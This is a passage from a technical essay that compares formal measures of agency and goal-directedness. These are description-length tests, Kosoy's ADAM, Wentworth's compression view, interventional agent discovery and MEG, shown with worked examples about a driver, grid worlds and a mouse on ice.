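where each L is a total code length. If the two kinds of model start out equally probable, an agent model that is 5 bits shorter has odds of 32 to 1, or a probability of 32/33 ≈ 0.97. The 14.6 bits in the car example give odds of about 25,000 to 1. The starting odds matter when the gap is small. If only one candidate in a hundred is an agent, a lead of 5 bits gives 32 to 99, which is a probability of 0.24.

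### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give the fullest version of this test in *Agents and Devices*. They assume a clearly identified system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step, so someone must already have drawn the system's boundary. They then calculate the probability that the system is an agent rather than a *device*, their word for something a mechanism model describes.

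A device is any function that takes the inputs and outputs so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. Orseau and colleagues don't look for the best single device. They average over a whole class of them,

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x),

where x is the sequence of inputs, y the sequence of outputs, and w_d the weight that device d has before any data come in. Since the sum includes the best device, the code based on the average is never longer than the one that names this device and then uses it.

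The agent class takes more work, because each goal has to yield predictions. Orseau and colleagues start with a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each observation after each action. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every step, and the value of an action is the expected sum of these numbers from then on, with later steps counting for less. A perfectly rational agent would always take an action of the highest value. The agents in the model do so with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick one of the remaining actions at random. The analyst needn't know ε, because Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. With A possible actions, a single best one at each step, and k mistakes in T steps, the outputs have probability

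π_u(y | x) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × 1/(A − 1)^k,

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k mistakes among T steps. The corrections in the car example follow this formula.

A final average over goals, M_g = Σ w_u · π_u, completes the agent class. If there are finitely many goals, the simplest prior gives them equal weight, so that naming one of four goals costs 2 bits. Agents and devices each start with probability 1/2, and the result is

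P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The same calculation also gives the probability that the system has each goal. Agent models don't have to use utilities. For example, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats a system as if it were trying to maximise the probability of a single goal event.

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty in choosing the device class. In principle, one could include every program and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). But some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so they describe agents as devices. The agent model can then be shorter by at most the length of the planner, however long the record, and only because the planner's length isn't counted in the agent model. One remedy is a prior that also penalizes programs for their running time, including any time a device spends planning. But the agent model's planning time still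 isn't penalized, so almost anything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this by, for example, counting the goal's description length twice. They give no reason for doubling it rather than tripling it, and the choice could decide close cases.

### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues used much smaller classes in their experiments. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed places. Each of the four possible goals is to reach a different balloon.

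A device's only inputs are the contents of the cell in front of it (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and its last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, or nearly 300 trillion. Averaging over noisy versions of these devices gives each move a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 4), where N is how often the current context has come up and n is how often that move followed. The first move in a new context takes 2 bits to encode, and the number of bits falls as the triangle repeats itself.

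The experimenters steered the triangle along the paths below. Code lengths are in bits, converted from the natural logarithms that Orseau and colleagues report.

| Path | Device | Agent | Reported probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | 1.00 |
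| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | 0.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 93.0 | 43.7 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 0.08 |

The direct trip to the magenta balloon gives the agent model a lead of only 9.9 bits, because a device that mostly repeats its last move also fits the path fairly well. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon gives a larger lead, 16.6 bits. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, so getting there at all is evidence of a goal. For the path along the walls, the reported log-probability corresponds to 24.9 bits, but the two code lengths differ by 36.7 bits. The device model has a clear lead on either figure.

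Orseau and colleagues argue that the triangle that turns at walls only looks like an agent that wants to avoid them, because a simple reaction, always turning the same way in front of a wall, explains its behavior. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, since avoiding walls was not among the four goals. But their conclusion would probably hold if that goal were included. A wish to avoid walls doesn't determine whether to turn left or right, so the agent model would need extra bits to specify the direction at each wall, while a device model learns it once.

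To handle the change of balloon, Orseau and colleagues let the agent's goal switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). A switch at step 20 then adds about 6.4 bits to the description, 4.4 for its timing and 2 for the new goal. Without switching, the agent model of the same path needs 132.9 bits, more than the device model. So a system can change goals occasionally and still count as an agent, but if it switched every few steps, the added bits would cancel out the bits saved by describing it in terms of goals.

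The test only ranks the two models against each other, so it can strongly favor one even when both are poor. It gives the device a probability of 0.92 on the random path, although simply listing the 100 moves takes 200 bits, less than either model needs. An analyst can avoid this problem by adding the plain list as a third candidate, which here would be about 20 times as probable as the device and 240 times as probable as the agent.

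The agents also had access to the map and their position on it, while the devices had access to only one cell and one past move. Some of the agents' success may therefore be due to the map rather than to goals. A fairer comparison would give the devices the position as well, though this would help little on a single trip because almost every square is a new context.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grid worlds, and propose an easier measure to compute. They generate some policies (rules for choosing actions) at random, and others by choosing a random reward and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's score is how many times more likely the reward-based procedure is to produce it than the random procedure. They estimate this by training a classifier to guess which procedure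 produced each policy. With equal numbers of both kinds, a probability of 0.97 that a policy is reward-based again corresponds to odds of 32 to 1, or 5 bits.

Xu and Rivera tested policies on 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue to whether a policy was made for a reward was whether it stayed in the same state, which such policies did less often. They then trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B with feedback on either one token (a word or piece of a word) in each text or all of them, to represent rare or frequent rewards. A classifier could use the copies' internal activity to distinguish the two kinds, with some noise, even on a different set of mathematics problems.

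*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the step from rare feedback to goal-directedness as an example of how hard it is to say what such a classifier detects. It also argues more broadly that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one reports only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept most of this, since they call their probability subjective and let it depend on what the observer knows. The choice of classes remains open to dispute, but once the two classes and their weights are fixed, the fit is not a matter of taste. Given the 24 contexts and the four balloons, the circling triangle takes 28 fewer bits to describe as a device than as an agent.

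### Kosoy's measures

Orseau and colleagues ask how predictable a system becomes once one knows its goal. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, asks how hard it would be to do as well by that goal. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives several versions of her measure. In one of them, the score of a policy π is

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ log₂(1/p) − K(U, M) ].

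Here U is a utility function and M is an idealised computer that fixes the agent's initial beliefs by making environments with short programs on M more probable. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to specify both, and p is the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as π, judged by U and those beliefs. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no U and M that reach it. A policy scores highly if few others do as well on a goal that is easy to state.

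Suppose a driver passes ten junctions with two exits each, so there are 1,024 routes, and only one reaches the airport in time. If every route is equally likely in the random draw, p is 1/1,024 and the first term is 10 bits. If the goal and the beliefs take 4 bits to state, the driver scores 6. If 32 of the routes reached the airport in time, the first term would be 5 bits and the score would be 1. The goal "take exactly this route" makes p 1/1,024 whichever route a driver takes, but it takes 10 bits to state, so the score is 0.

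Kosoy's random draw favours policies with short programs, which keeps simple mechanical behaviour from scoring highly. If a car's steering jams, it might turn left at 100 junctions in a row. If all sequences of turns were equally likely, only one in 2¹⁰⁰ would do as well on the goal "always turn left". The car would then score 95, which is 100 bits minus 5 bits for describing the goal. But "always turn left" is also a short program. If that program takes about 5 bits, Kosoy's draw produces it about once in 32 times, and the car scores about 0.

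The version that Kosoy slightly prefers is the *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure*, or ADAM. It replaces the random draw by the length of a program:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by U. If the shortest program that matches a policy takes 60 bits, and its goal and beliefs take 20, the score is at least 40. Up to a constant, the score can't exceed the length of the policy's own shortest program, and Kosoy suggests reading it as the number of bits in that program that contribute to agency.

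But in a small, known environment, a short program could match any agent by containing the goal and a search for the best way to reach it, so the score would never exceed the length of the search. The same planner limits the test by Orseau and colleagues when they admit all programs. Kosoy avoids this limit by using beliefs that cover every computable environment. No program can find the best policy for such beliefs, and some policies have arbitrarily high scores. The score is infinite for AIXI, an ideal agent with such beliefs that Marcus Hutter defined and that no computer can run.

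The definition of ADAM is complete, but Kosoy calls it tentative, and nobody can calculate it for a real system. She expects to replace its beliefs with ones that take limited computing power into account. It is also unknown whether the two versions above always agree up to a constant. Kosoy conjectures that a simple random procedure is unlikely to produce an agentic policy. She also conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from minor differences. That conjecture was false as first stated, and she leaves open whether another version holds.

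That hope puts Kosoy at odds with Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function, because any system can be described as wanting to do exactly what it does. Kosoy answers that such a goal is about as long as the policy, so subtracting the goal's length leaves nothing. This rules out that goal, but other pairings of goal and planner can be both short and wrong.

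Like Orseau and colleagues, Kosoy begins with a policy, and so with fixed inputs and outputs. She says it is unclear where these lie for a human. They might be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical potentials at the edge of the brain or of the cortex, and perhaps a person's inner monologue counts too. She proposes combining ADAM with *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory meant to define which computations are taking place in the universe. ADAM would then pick out the computations that are agents, and no one would have to choose a spatial boundary. She adds that she doesn't know what result this would give for humans.

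### Compressing the world

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth connects goals with code lengths differently. Building a house turns many possible piles of timber into much the same result. If a code assigns short strings to worlds with a house and long strings to worlds without one, building a house reduces the number of bits needed to describe the world in that code. Wentworth shows that this description fits any expected utility maximiser.

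Suppose a trip can end in four ways, and a fixed model M gives them these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability under M | Code length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 |
| Slightly late | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 |
| Very late | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0 |
| Never arrives | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0 |

M represents the driver's goal rather than a forecast, so outcomes she likes have high probabilities in it. In each row, the utility is 3 minus the code length, so the option with the highest expected utility always has the shortest expected code. For example, if the motorway gets her there on time with probability 0.5 and slightly late otherwise, its expected utility is 1.5 and its expected code length is 1.5 bits. If the back roads get her there on time with probability 0.8 and otherwise not at all, the figures are 1.6 and 1.4 bits.

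To go from utilities to a model, one sets

P(x | M) = 2^(αu(x)) / Σ 2^(αu(x′)),

where α is any positive number and the sum is over all outcomes. With α = 1, the utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0 become 4, 2, 1 and 1, and dividing by 8 gives back the probabilities in the table. Other values of α give other codes and the same choices, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves an agent's preferences as they were. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum may be infinite, and then only differences between code lengths have a meaning.

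Wentworth interprets the result by splitting the expected code length into the entropy of the actual outcomes and their *divergence* from M, which is the number of extra bits needed because the outcomes don't follow M's probabilities. If the driver is certain to be on time, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 1 bit. If her outcomes follow M exactly, the divergence is 0 but the entropy is 1.75 bits. She prefers the certainty, so she is not only "making the world look like M" but also reducing the entropy. When her choices can't affect the entropy, she is only making the world look like M. Wentworth adds that one can always describe the world so that this condition holds, by including the random events that she decided not to rely on.

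Wentworth's code describes the world, whereas the test by Orseau and colleagues uses a code for the system's behaviour. An optimiser shortens the message in Wentworth's fixed code by changing the world. In the test for agency, the analyst shortens the message by finding a better model of a fixed record of behaviour. A system can therefore meet one criterion without meeting the other. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point makes the world more compressible under the model "the ball is at the bottom", but a mechanism model of the ball is already very short. A driver who searches all day for a closed airport does not make the world more compressible, but her goal may still give the shortest account of her turns.

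Wentworth's result and the test for agency also differ in how much they depend on where the boundary is drawn. Wentworth's result is about which outcomes become more predictable, and those usually lie outside the agent. He points out that his definition doesn't even require a separate part that does the optimising, so it can identify a target without locating the optimiser. The test for agency does depend on the boundary, because moving it changes what counts as an input. In the example of the 20 junctions, the candidate part was the car with everything in it, and the agent model needed 14.6 fewer bits. Now suppose the driver doesn't know the area, the navigation device shows the best exit every time, and the analyst takes the driver alone as the candidate, with the display as one of her inputs. The rule "take the exit shown" takes 8 bits to state and makes the same 2 errors as the agent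 model, so it needs 23.1 bits in total against the agent model's 25.1, which makes the odds 4 to 1 that the driver is a mechanism.

The two tests describe parts with different inputs, so the agent model's greater lead under the wider boundary doesn't show that this boundary is right. To choose between boundaries, an analyst has to encode the same complete record under each, including what the display showed, as when comparing ways of grouping several parts. The example does show that a person can fail the test while carrying out a plan made elsewhere, even if she chose the destination herself before the record began.

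### Thermostats, copied planners and poor players

A thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. Orseau and colleagues, who take the example from Dennett, treat it as a borderline case because the mechanical model, "heat when it is too cold", and the agent model, "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple. If the set temperature is one of 32 values, both models need 5 bits to specify it, and both predict every switch. If the agent model needs 2 more bits to state that the thermostat is pursuing something, the odds are 4 to 1 against agency. The gap is still 2 bits after a thousand readings, because the models always make the same predictions. Their predictions would differ if somebody rewired the heater so that switching it on cooled the room, but that doesn't happen in ordinary use.

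A *lookup table*, which only lists an action for every situation, raises a different problem. *Goals and short descriptions* compares such tables with policies that a learning program develops from a simple reward, and observes that most tables have no description much shorter than the table itself. On a grid with 100 squares and four moves, for example, a table has 100 entries of 2 bits each, or 200 bits. There are 2²⁰⁰ such tables but fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 190 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that short.

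A table copied from a planner is one of the exceptions. If the planner was heading for one of four balloons, naming the balloon takes 2 bits, and the planning method then determines all 100 entries. The test therefore classifies the table as an agent, although nothing in it compares consequences. Orseau and colleagues welcome such results. They give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without the program's search through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

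This answer is right for someone who uses agent models only to predict, but it may be wrong for someone who wants to know which parts belong to the agent, because the planning happened in whatever produced the table, perhaps years earlier and in another machine. A record of behaviour in unchanged surroundings can't distinguish a table from a planner. In the experiments by Orseau and colleagues the balloons never moved, so a triangle with a memorised route would have received the same probabilities as one that planned. If someone moved the magenta balloon, the triangle with the memorised route would still go to where the balloon used to be.

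An agent that is bad at pursuing its goal can pass the test, but only on a long record. In the grid world, a random mover picks the single best move a quarter of the time, and describing its moves takes 2 bits each. Given the goal, describing the moves of an agent that picks the best move half the time takes 1.79 bits each, a saving of 0.21 bits per move. If describing the goal takes 10 bits, the savings offset that after about 48 moves.

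The error rate ε can also exceed 3/4. Suppose a system makes 100 moves and never makes the best move towards the red balloon. Encoding its moves with the red balloon as its goal and a very high error rate takes about 167 bits, compared with 200 for the plain list. The shorter encoding reflects a real pattern, since avoiding the balloon so consistently is not chance, but it labels an aversion as a desire. An analyst should check the estimated error rate before reporting a goal.

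Treating all mistakes as equally likely is also unrealistic. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts maximum causal entropy, a method from research on inferring goals from behaviour. For a single choice, this method gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is its expected value and β measures competence. Suppose the driver can take the back roads, worth 9.0 to her, the motorway, worth 8.2, or a road that ends at a quarry, worth 0. With β = 1, the probabilities are 0.69, 0.31 and less than 0.0001. If she takes the motorway, describing her mistake takes 1.7 bits. Under the formula used by Orseau and colleagues, with the same 0.69 for the best option, the motorway and the quarry would each have probability 0.155, and either mistake would take 2.7 bits to describe. Giving small mistakes more probability than large ones thus makes it possible to recognise a mediocre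 agent from a shorter record.

A driver may also go wrong because her map is out of date. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent's model of its environment to be imperfect, so an analyst can add her false belief to the agent model. If showing a closed bridge as open is one of 64 possible errors in the map, specifying the belief takes 6 bits. Including it is worthwhile if it shortens the description of her otherwise unexplained turns by more than 6 bits.

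Unlike Orseau and colleagues' method, Kosoy's measure can miss an agent that performs poorly. Consider a chess beginner who tries to win but loses every game to a strong opponent. A random player would lose every game too, so p is 1, the first term is 0, and the score for the goal of winning is negative. Orseau and colleagues could still detect her goal from the way she protects her king and captures undefended pieces. Kosoy set out to measure how effectively a system pursues a goal, and a beginner who always loses isn't effective. But an analyst drawing a boundary needs to include the parts that are trying and failing, and the predictability of the moves is a better guide for that purpose.

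## Testing by intervention whether a part responds to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. To show why observed behaviour is not enough to identify an agent, the paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a valve could, but it isn't there in order to stop the water. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size, whereas a plumber would have looked for a bigger plug.

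Based on this definition, Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of code lengths. The comparison uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent. It also provides little evidence when a system makes a single two-way choice, because a one-bit record can't be shortened by much. An intervention can still test such a system, because even a single choice may change when its consequences do.

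Two systems can also produce similar records for different reasons. *From Prediction to Self* (2026), a study of very small neural systems, includes a control group in which the system's actions are replaced by random noise with the same mean, variance and correlation from one moment to the next. Those statistics alone can't distinguish the two groups, although the system's internal state affects the actions only in the group without the noise.

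### Mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variable. An *object-level variable* describes what happens on one occasion, such as which exit a driver takes. A *mechanism variable* describes the rule that determines it, such as how her exit depends on the signs she sees. They write the mechanism of a variable D as D̃. A *mechanised causal graph* has a node for every variable and every mechanism, with an arrow from one node to another wherever changing the first directly changes the second.

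An arrow from the mechanism of an outcome to the mechanism of a decision means that changing how the outcome is produced changes the decision rule. Such an arrow usually represents learning over repeated trials, although it seems to run backwards in time because a decision precedes its outcome. For example, if a program repeatedly chooses among several options and gets a reward each time, early rewards influence later choices. If we merge all the rounds into one, that influence becomes an arrow from the reward mechanism to the choice rule.

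It therefore matters whether the system can find out about a change. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), the source of this kind of graph, distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. If an experimenter moves a mouse's cheese permanently and lets the mouse learn where it is, but the mouse still runs to the old place, that is evidence against its being an agent. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, without the mouse noticing, running to the old place is not evidence either way.

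### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the chosen side (X) with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The mechanisms of X and U are p and q, and the table shows what happens when an experimenter changes them.

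| Change | p | q | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ice usually reverses the choice | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the changes goes right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. To find this out without assuming that the mouse wants anything, the experimenter follows these steps:

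1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, fix all the others, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if it changes.
2. For each arrow from a mechanism W̃ to a mechanism Ṽ, stop W from affecting anything else, and check whether Ṽ still responds to W̃.
3. Stop V from affecting anything else, and check that Ṽ no longer responds to W̃. If the arrow passes both checks, call it *terminal*.
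4. For each terminal arrow, label V a decision and W a utility. Assign decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect to the same agent.

The second step distinguishes ends from means, and the third distinguishes a rule that adapts because of its effects from one that changes for some other reason.

For the mouse, the first step gives arrows to D̃ from both X̃ and Ũ, because changing either p or q can reverse the best choice. The arrow from Ũ is terminal. The second step leaves the response unchanged because U affects nothing else, and the third step removes the response because the mouse has no reason to respond to q if its choice no longer affects where it ends up. The arrow from X̃ fails the second step, because the mouse has no reason to care about the ice once the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore finds one agent, with D as its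 decision, U as its utility and X as a means. It would find no agent in a clockwork mouse that always went right, because there would be no arrows into D̃.

The procedure needs many experiments. If each of the six variables and mechanisms has two settings, the first step alone can take 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments. With 20 variables it could take more than ten million, though Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist.

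"Discovering Agents" also applies its graphs to a proposal for stopping recommendation systems from pushing users towards extreme views. The proposal rewards a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. An ordinary diagram suggests that the system then has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the model was trained on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, which in turn changes the system's policy. The mechanised graph includes this route, so the system's influence on users may still be goal-directed.

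### What the theorems assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent, and contains at least one of each.
2. Every agent chooses what is best for it after every change of mechanism.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good rules without a reason.
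4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes by any deterministic rule.

Two further theorems show that one can translate between mechanised graphs and the diagrams used in game theory without losing anything, though one direction requires some extra conditions.

The fourth assumption, that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, is close to the definition. The second is unrealistic for animals and most programs, which adapt slowly and imperfectly. The procedure can still find decisions under weaker conditions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

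The first assumption fails when two agents share a utility. In one example, a robot and the human it helps want the same outcome, but the robot has to infer the human's preferences from the human's actions. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. The assumption also fails when an agent's decision affects its own utility only through another agent's response, and the procedure then misses the first agent.

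A definition based on rational response also has to exclude trivial goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that every variable responds rationally to a utility that is the same whatever happens. The paper therefore calls something a *non-trivial agent* only if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the rock.

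### How the test moves the boundary

If someone rewires a heater so that switching it on cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents*. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled rooms, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which rewards shape a policy. The finished policy is fixed and generally not an agent, but the training process is one because it would have produced a different policy if the program's actions had had different effects.

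A table of actions copied from a planner passes the description-length test of Orseau and colleagues because a goal describes it briefly, but it fails the intervention test because it wouldn't change if its actions had other effects. The intervention test is more useful for finding where the adapting happens, though that may be far from the original part. For example, an insect keeps a reflex fixed by natural selection even after the reflex stops being useful, but its descendants may lose it over many generations. By this reasoning, the agent would include the process of selection, which few people would call an agent. The result depends heavily on how long the analyst waits for a response.

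On the drive to the airport, three changes separate the parts:

- If turning the steering wheel left now sends the car right, the driver learns to steer the other way. The car and the navigation device don't adjust.
- If a bridge closes and the map is updated, the device displays another route. A driver who doesn't know the area turns differently only because the display has changed.
- If the flight leaves from another airport, the driver enters a new destination. With the old destination still entered, the device goes on displaying the way there.

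So the driver adapts the steering and the destination, and the device adapts the route. This does not settle whether they form one agent or two.

A fixed program can also adapt if its input describes what its actions do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. In grids where it needed a key to open a door, it always picked up the key. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. The model responded strongly to the change in consequences, but not completely, since 75% of its remaining mistakes were moves towards the key.

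It is debatable whether the model changed its policy or applied one policy to a new input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, raises this objection to the whole approach. A diagram of the same mouse can show the position of the cheese as a mechanism or as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, and the procedure finds an agent only when the position is shown as a mechanism. Defining mechanisms as whatever stays fixed over many trials makes the distinction less arbitrary, but the analyst still has to choose the trials.

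### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need mechanism variables and comes in degrees. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than a uniform guess does. For each level of success at the goal, one takes the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single decision, an option worth v again has a probability proportional to e^(βv), with β for competence. The score is

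MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(D) − log₂(1/n)],

where D is the option taken, n is the number of options, π_β(D) is the probability that the goal-based policy gives to D, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. With several decisions, one adds up their terms.

Suppose a driver reaches a fork where the road to the airport is worth 1 to her and the other road is worth 0. She takes the airport road 90% of the time. A uniform guess gives each road a probability of 1/2, so describing her choice takes 1 bit. The best-fitting policy has β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and gives the airport road a probability of 0.9. Under that policy, describing her choice takes 0.15 bits when she takes the airport road and 3.32 bits when she doesn't, or 0.47 bits on average. Her goal-directedness is the difference, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It would be 0.28 bits if she took the airport road 80% of the time, and 1 bit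 if she always took it.

If both roads led to the airport equally quickly, the score would be 0 however consistently she chose one, because knowing a goal that her choice can't affect doesn't help predict that choice. Doubling the values of the roads halves β and leaves the score unchanged. A driver who took the wrong road 90% of the time would also score 0.53 bits, but with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to such a score if one wants to distinguish avoiding an outcome from pursuing it.

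When the goal is unknown, an analyst searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. This search can't always distinguish a final goal from a step towards it. Suppose a woman is driving to the airport, and her driving affects whether she catches her flight only through when she arrives. Then she must score at least as high for reaching the airport as for catching the flight. The analyst can therefore find evidence of a goal without following the consequences far into the future, but Kenton and colleagues' terminal arrows distinguish ends from means better.

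MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The agent gained 10 points in a goal square, lost 10 on the cliff and lost 1 anywhere else. In one experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal region and used the measure to score the best policy for each size. The scores below use natural logarithms, and multiplying them by 1.44 converts them to bits.

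| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal predicts well. If the search can find the actual reward, the other score should be at least as high as the score for that reward. It is lower in the first row, which can happen because the search guarantees only a lower bound.

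In the other experiment, they mixed random moves into the policy. With a 10% chance of a random move at each step, the score for the actual reward was 2.4 and the score for the best utility function found was 26.1. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The low score at 10% is surprising for a nearly optimal policy. A likely reason is that in the model, mistakes are much rarer when they lose more reward, but a random move is as likely to go towards the cliff as in any other direction.

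In unchanged surroundings, MEG alone doesn't distinguish a driver who plans from one who repeats a memorised route. Both can take the right road 90% of the time and score 0.53 bits. If the two roads swap destinations on half of all trips, and both drivers are told, the planner still takes the right road 90% of the time and scores 0.53 bits over all trips. The other driver takes it on only half of all trips and scores 0. The analyst has to include both kinds of trip, because on the swapped trips alone the memorised route would score 0.53 bits, as if the driver wanted to avoid the airport. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using interventions in this way but leave it to future work.

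They also state other limits. Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the environment, which may take too much computation in large systems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different places. The score also depends on the choice of variables. Any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

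*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that a goal can always be made more specific. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with another piece, but each experiment can only distinguish goals that would lead the mouse to behave differently in it.

### Allowing for ability

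Failure to respond may also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random).

Researchers had language models build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely, and tested their measuring skill separately. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, a model that measures as well as it can would reach 17 cm, and the model actually reaches 16.5 cm. It has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement, so its score is 0.75. Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. A weak agent that does its best can still score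 1, but the method requires a stated goal and a way to test each skill.

### When nobody can intervene

Analysts can't restructure a government to test it, or close a bridge to see what a driver does. They can look for changes that happened anyway, such as a flood closing a bridge, or experiment on a simulation. Otherwise the record may not show whether a part responds to consequences, even in a system already known to be an agent.

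*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system knows how each treatment affects patients' blood pressure and recovery in its usual setting. A second drug then fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had before. Two models of the world fit everything in the record, but treatment 1 is better by 0.6 in one and worse by 0.4 in the other. Without knowing which model the system uses, we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

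Bellot and colleagues derive limits on what remains possible. In this example, the advantage that the system sees in treatment 1 must be at least

P₁(level, recovery) + P₀(level, no recovery) − 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities in the record under treatments 1 and 0, and "level" means that the patient already has the new blood pressure. The value is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the system might still prefer treatment 0. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, and 80% of them had recovered with treatment 1 but only 20% with treatment 0, the value would be 0.72 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.44, and treatment 0 would be ruled out. A record is thus most informative about changes that resemble common situations in it. These limits assume that the system chooses what it believes is best, so they can't show that it is an agent in the first place.

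### When the variables assume the answer

Labels such as "decision" depend on what else is in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a blueprint, the thermometer made from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three included, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the utility if the reading is left out instead. They advise choosing variables that one knows how to measure and change, and making sure that no variable's value logically rules out a value of another. Interventions can't make up for missing variables, so a model with only "the exit taken" still shows a single decision for the car, driver and device together.

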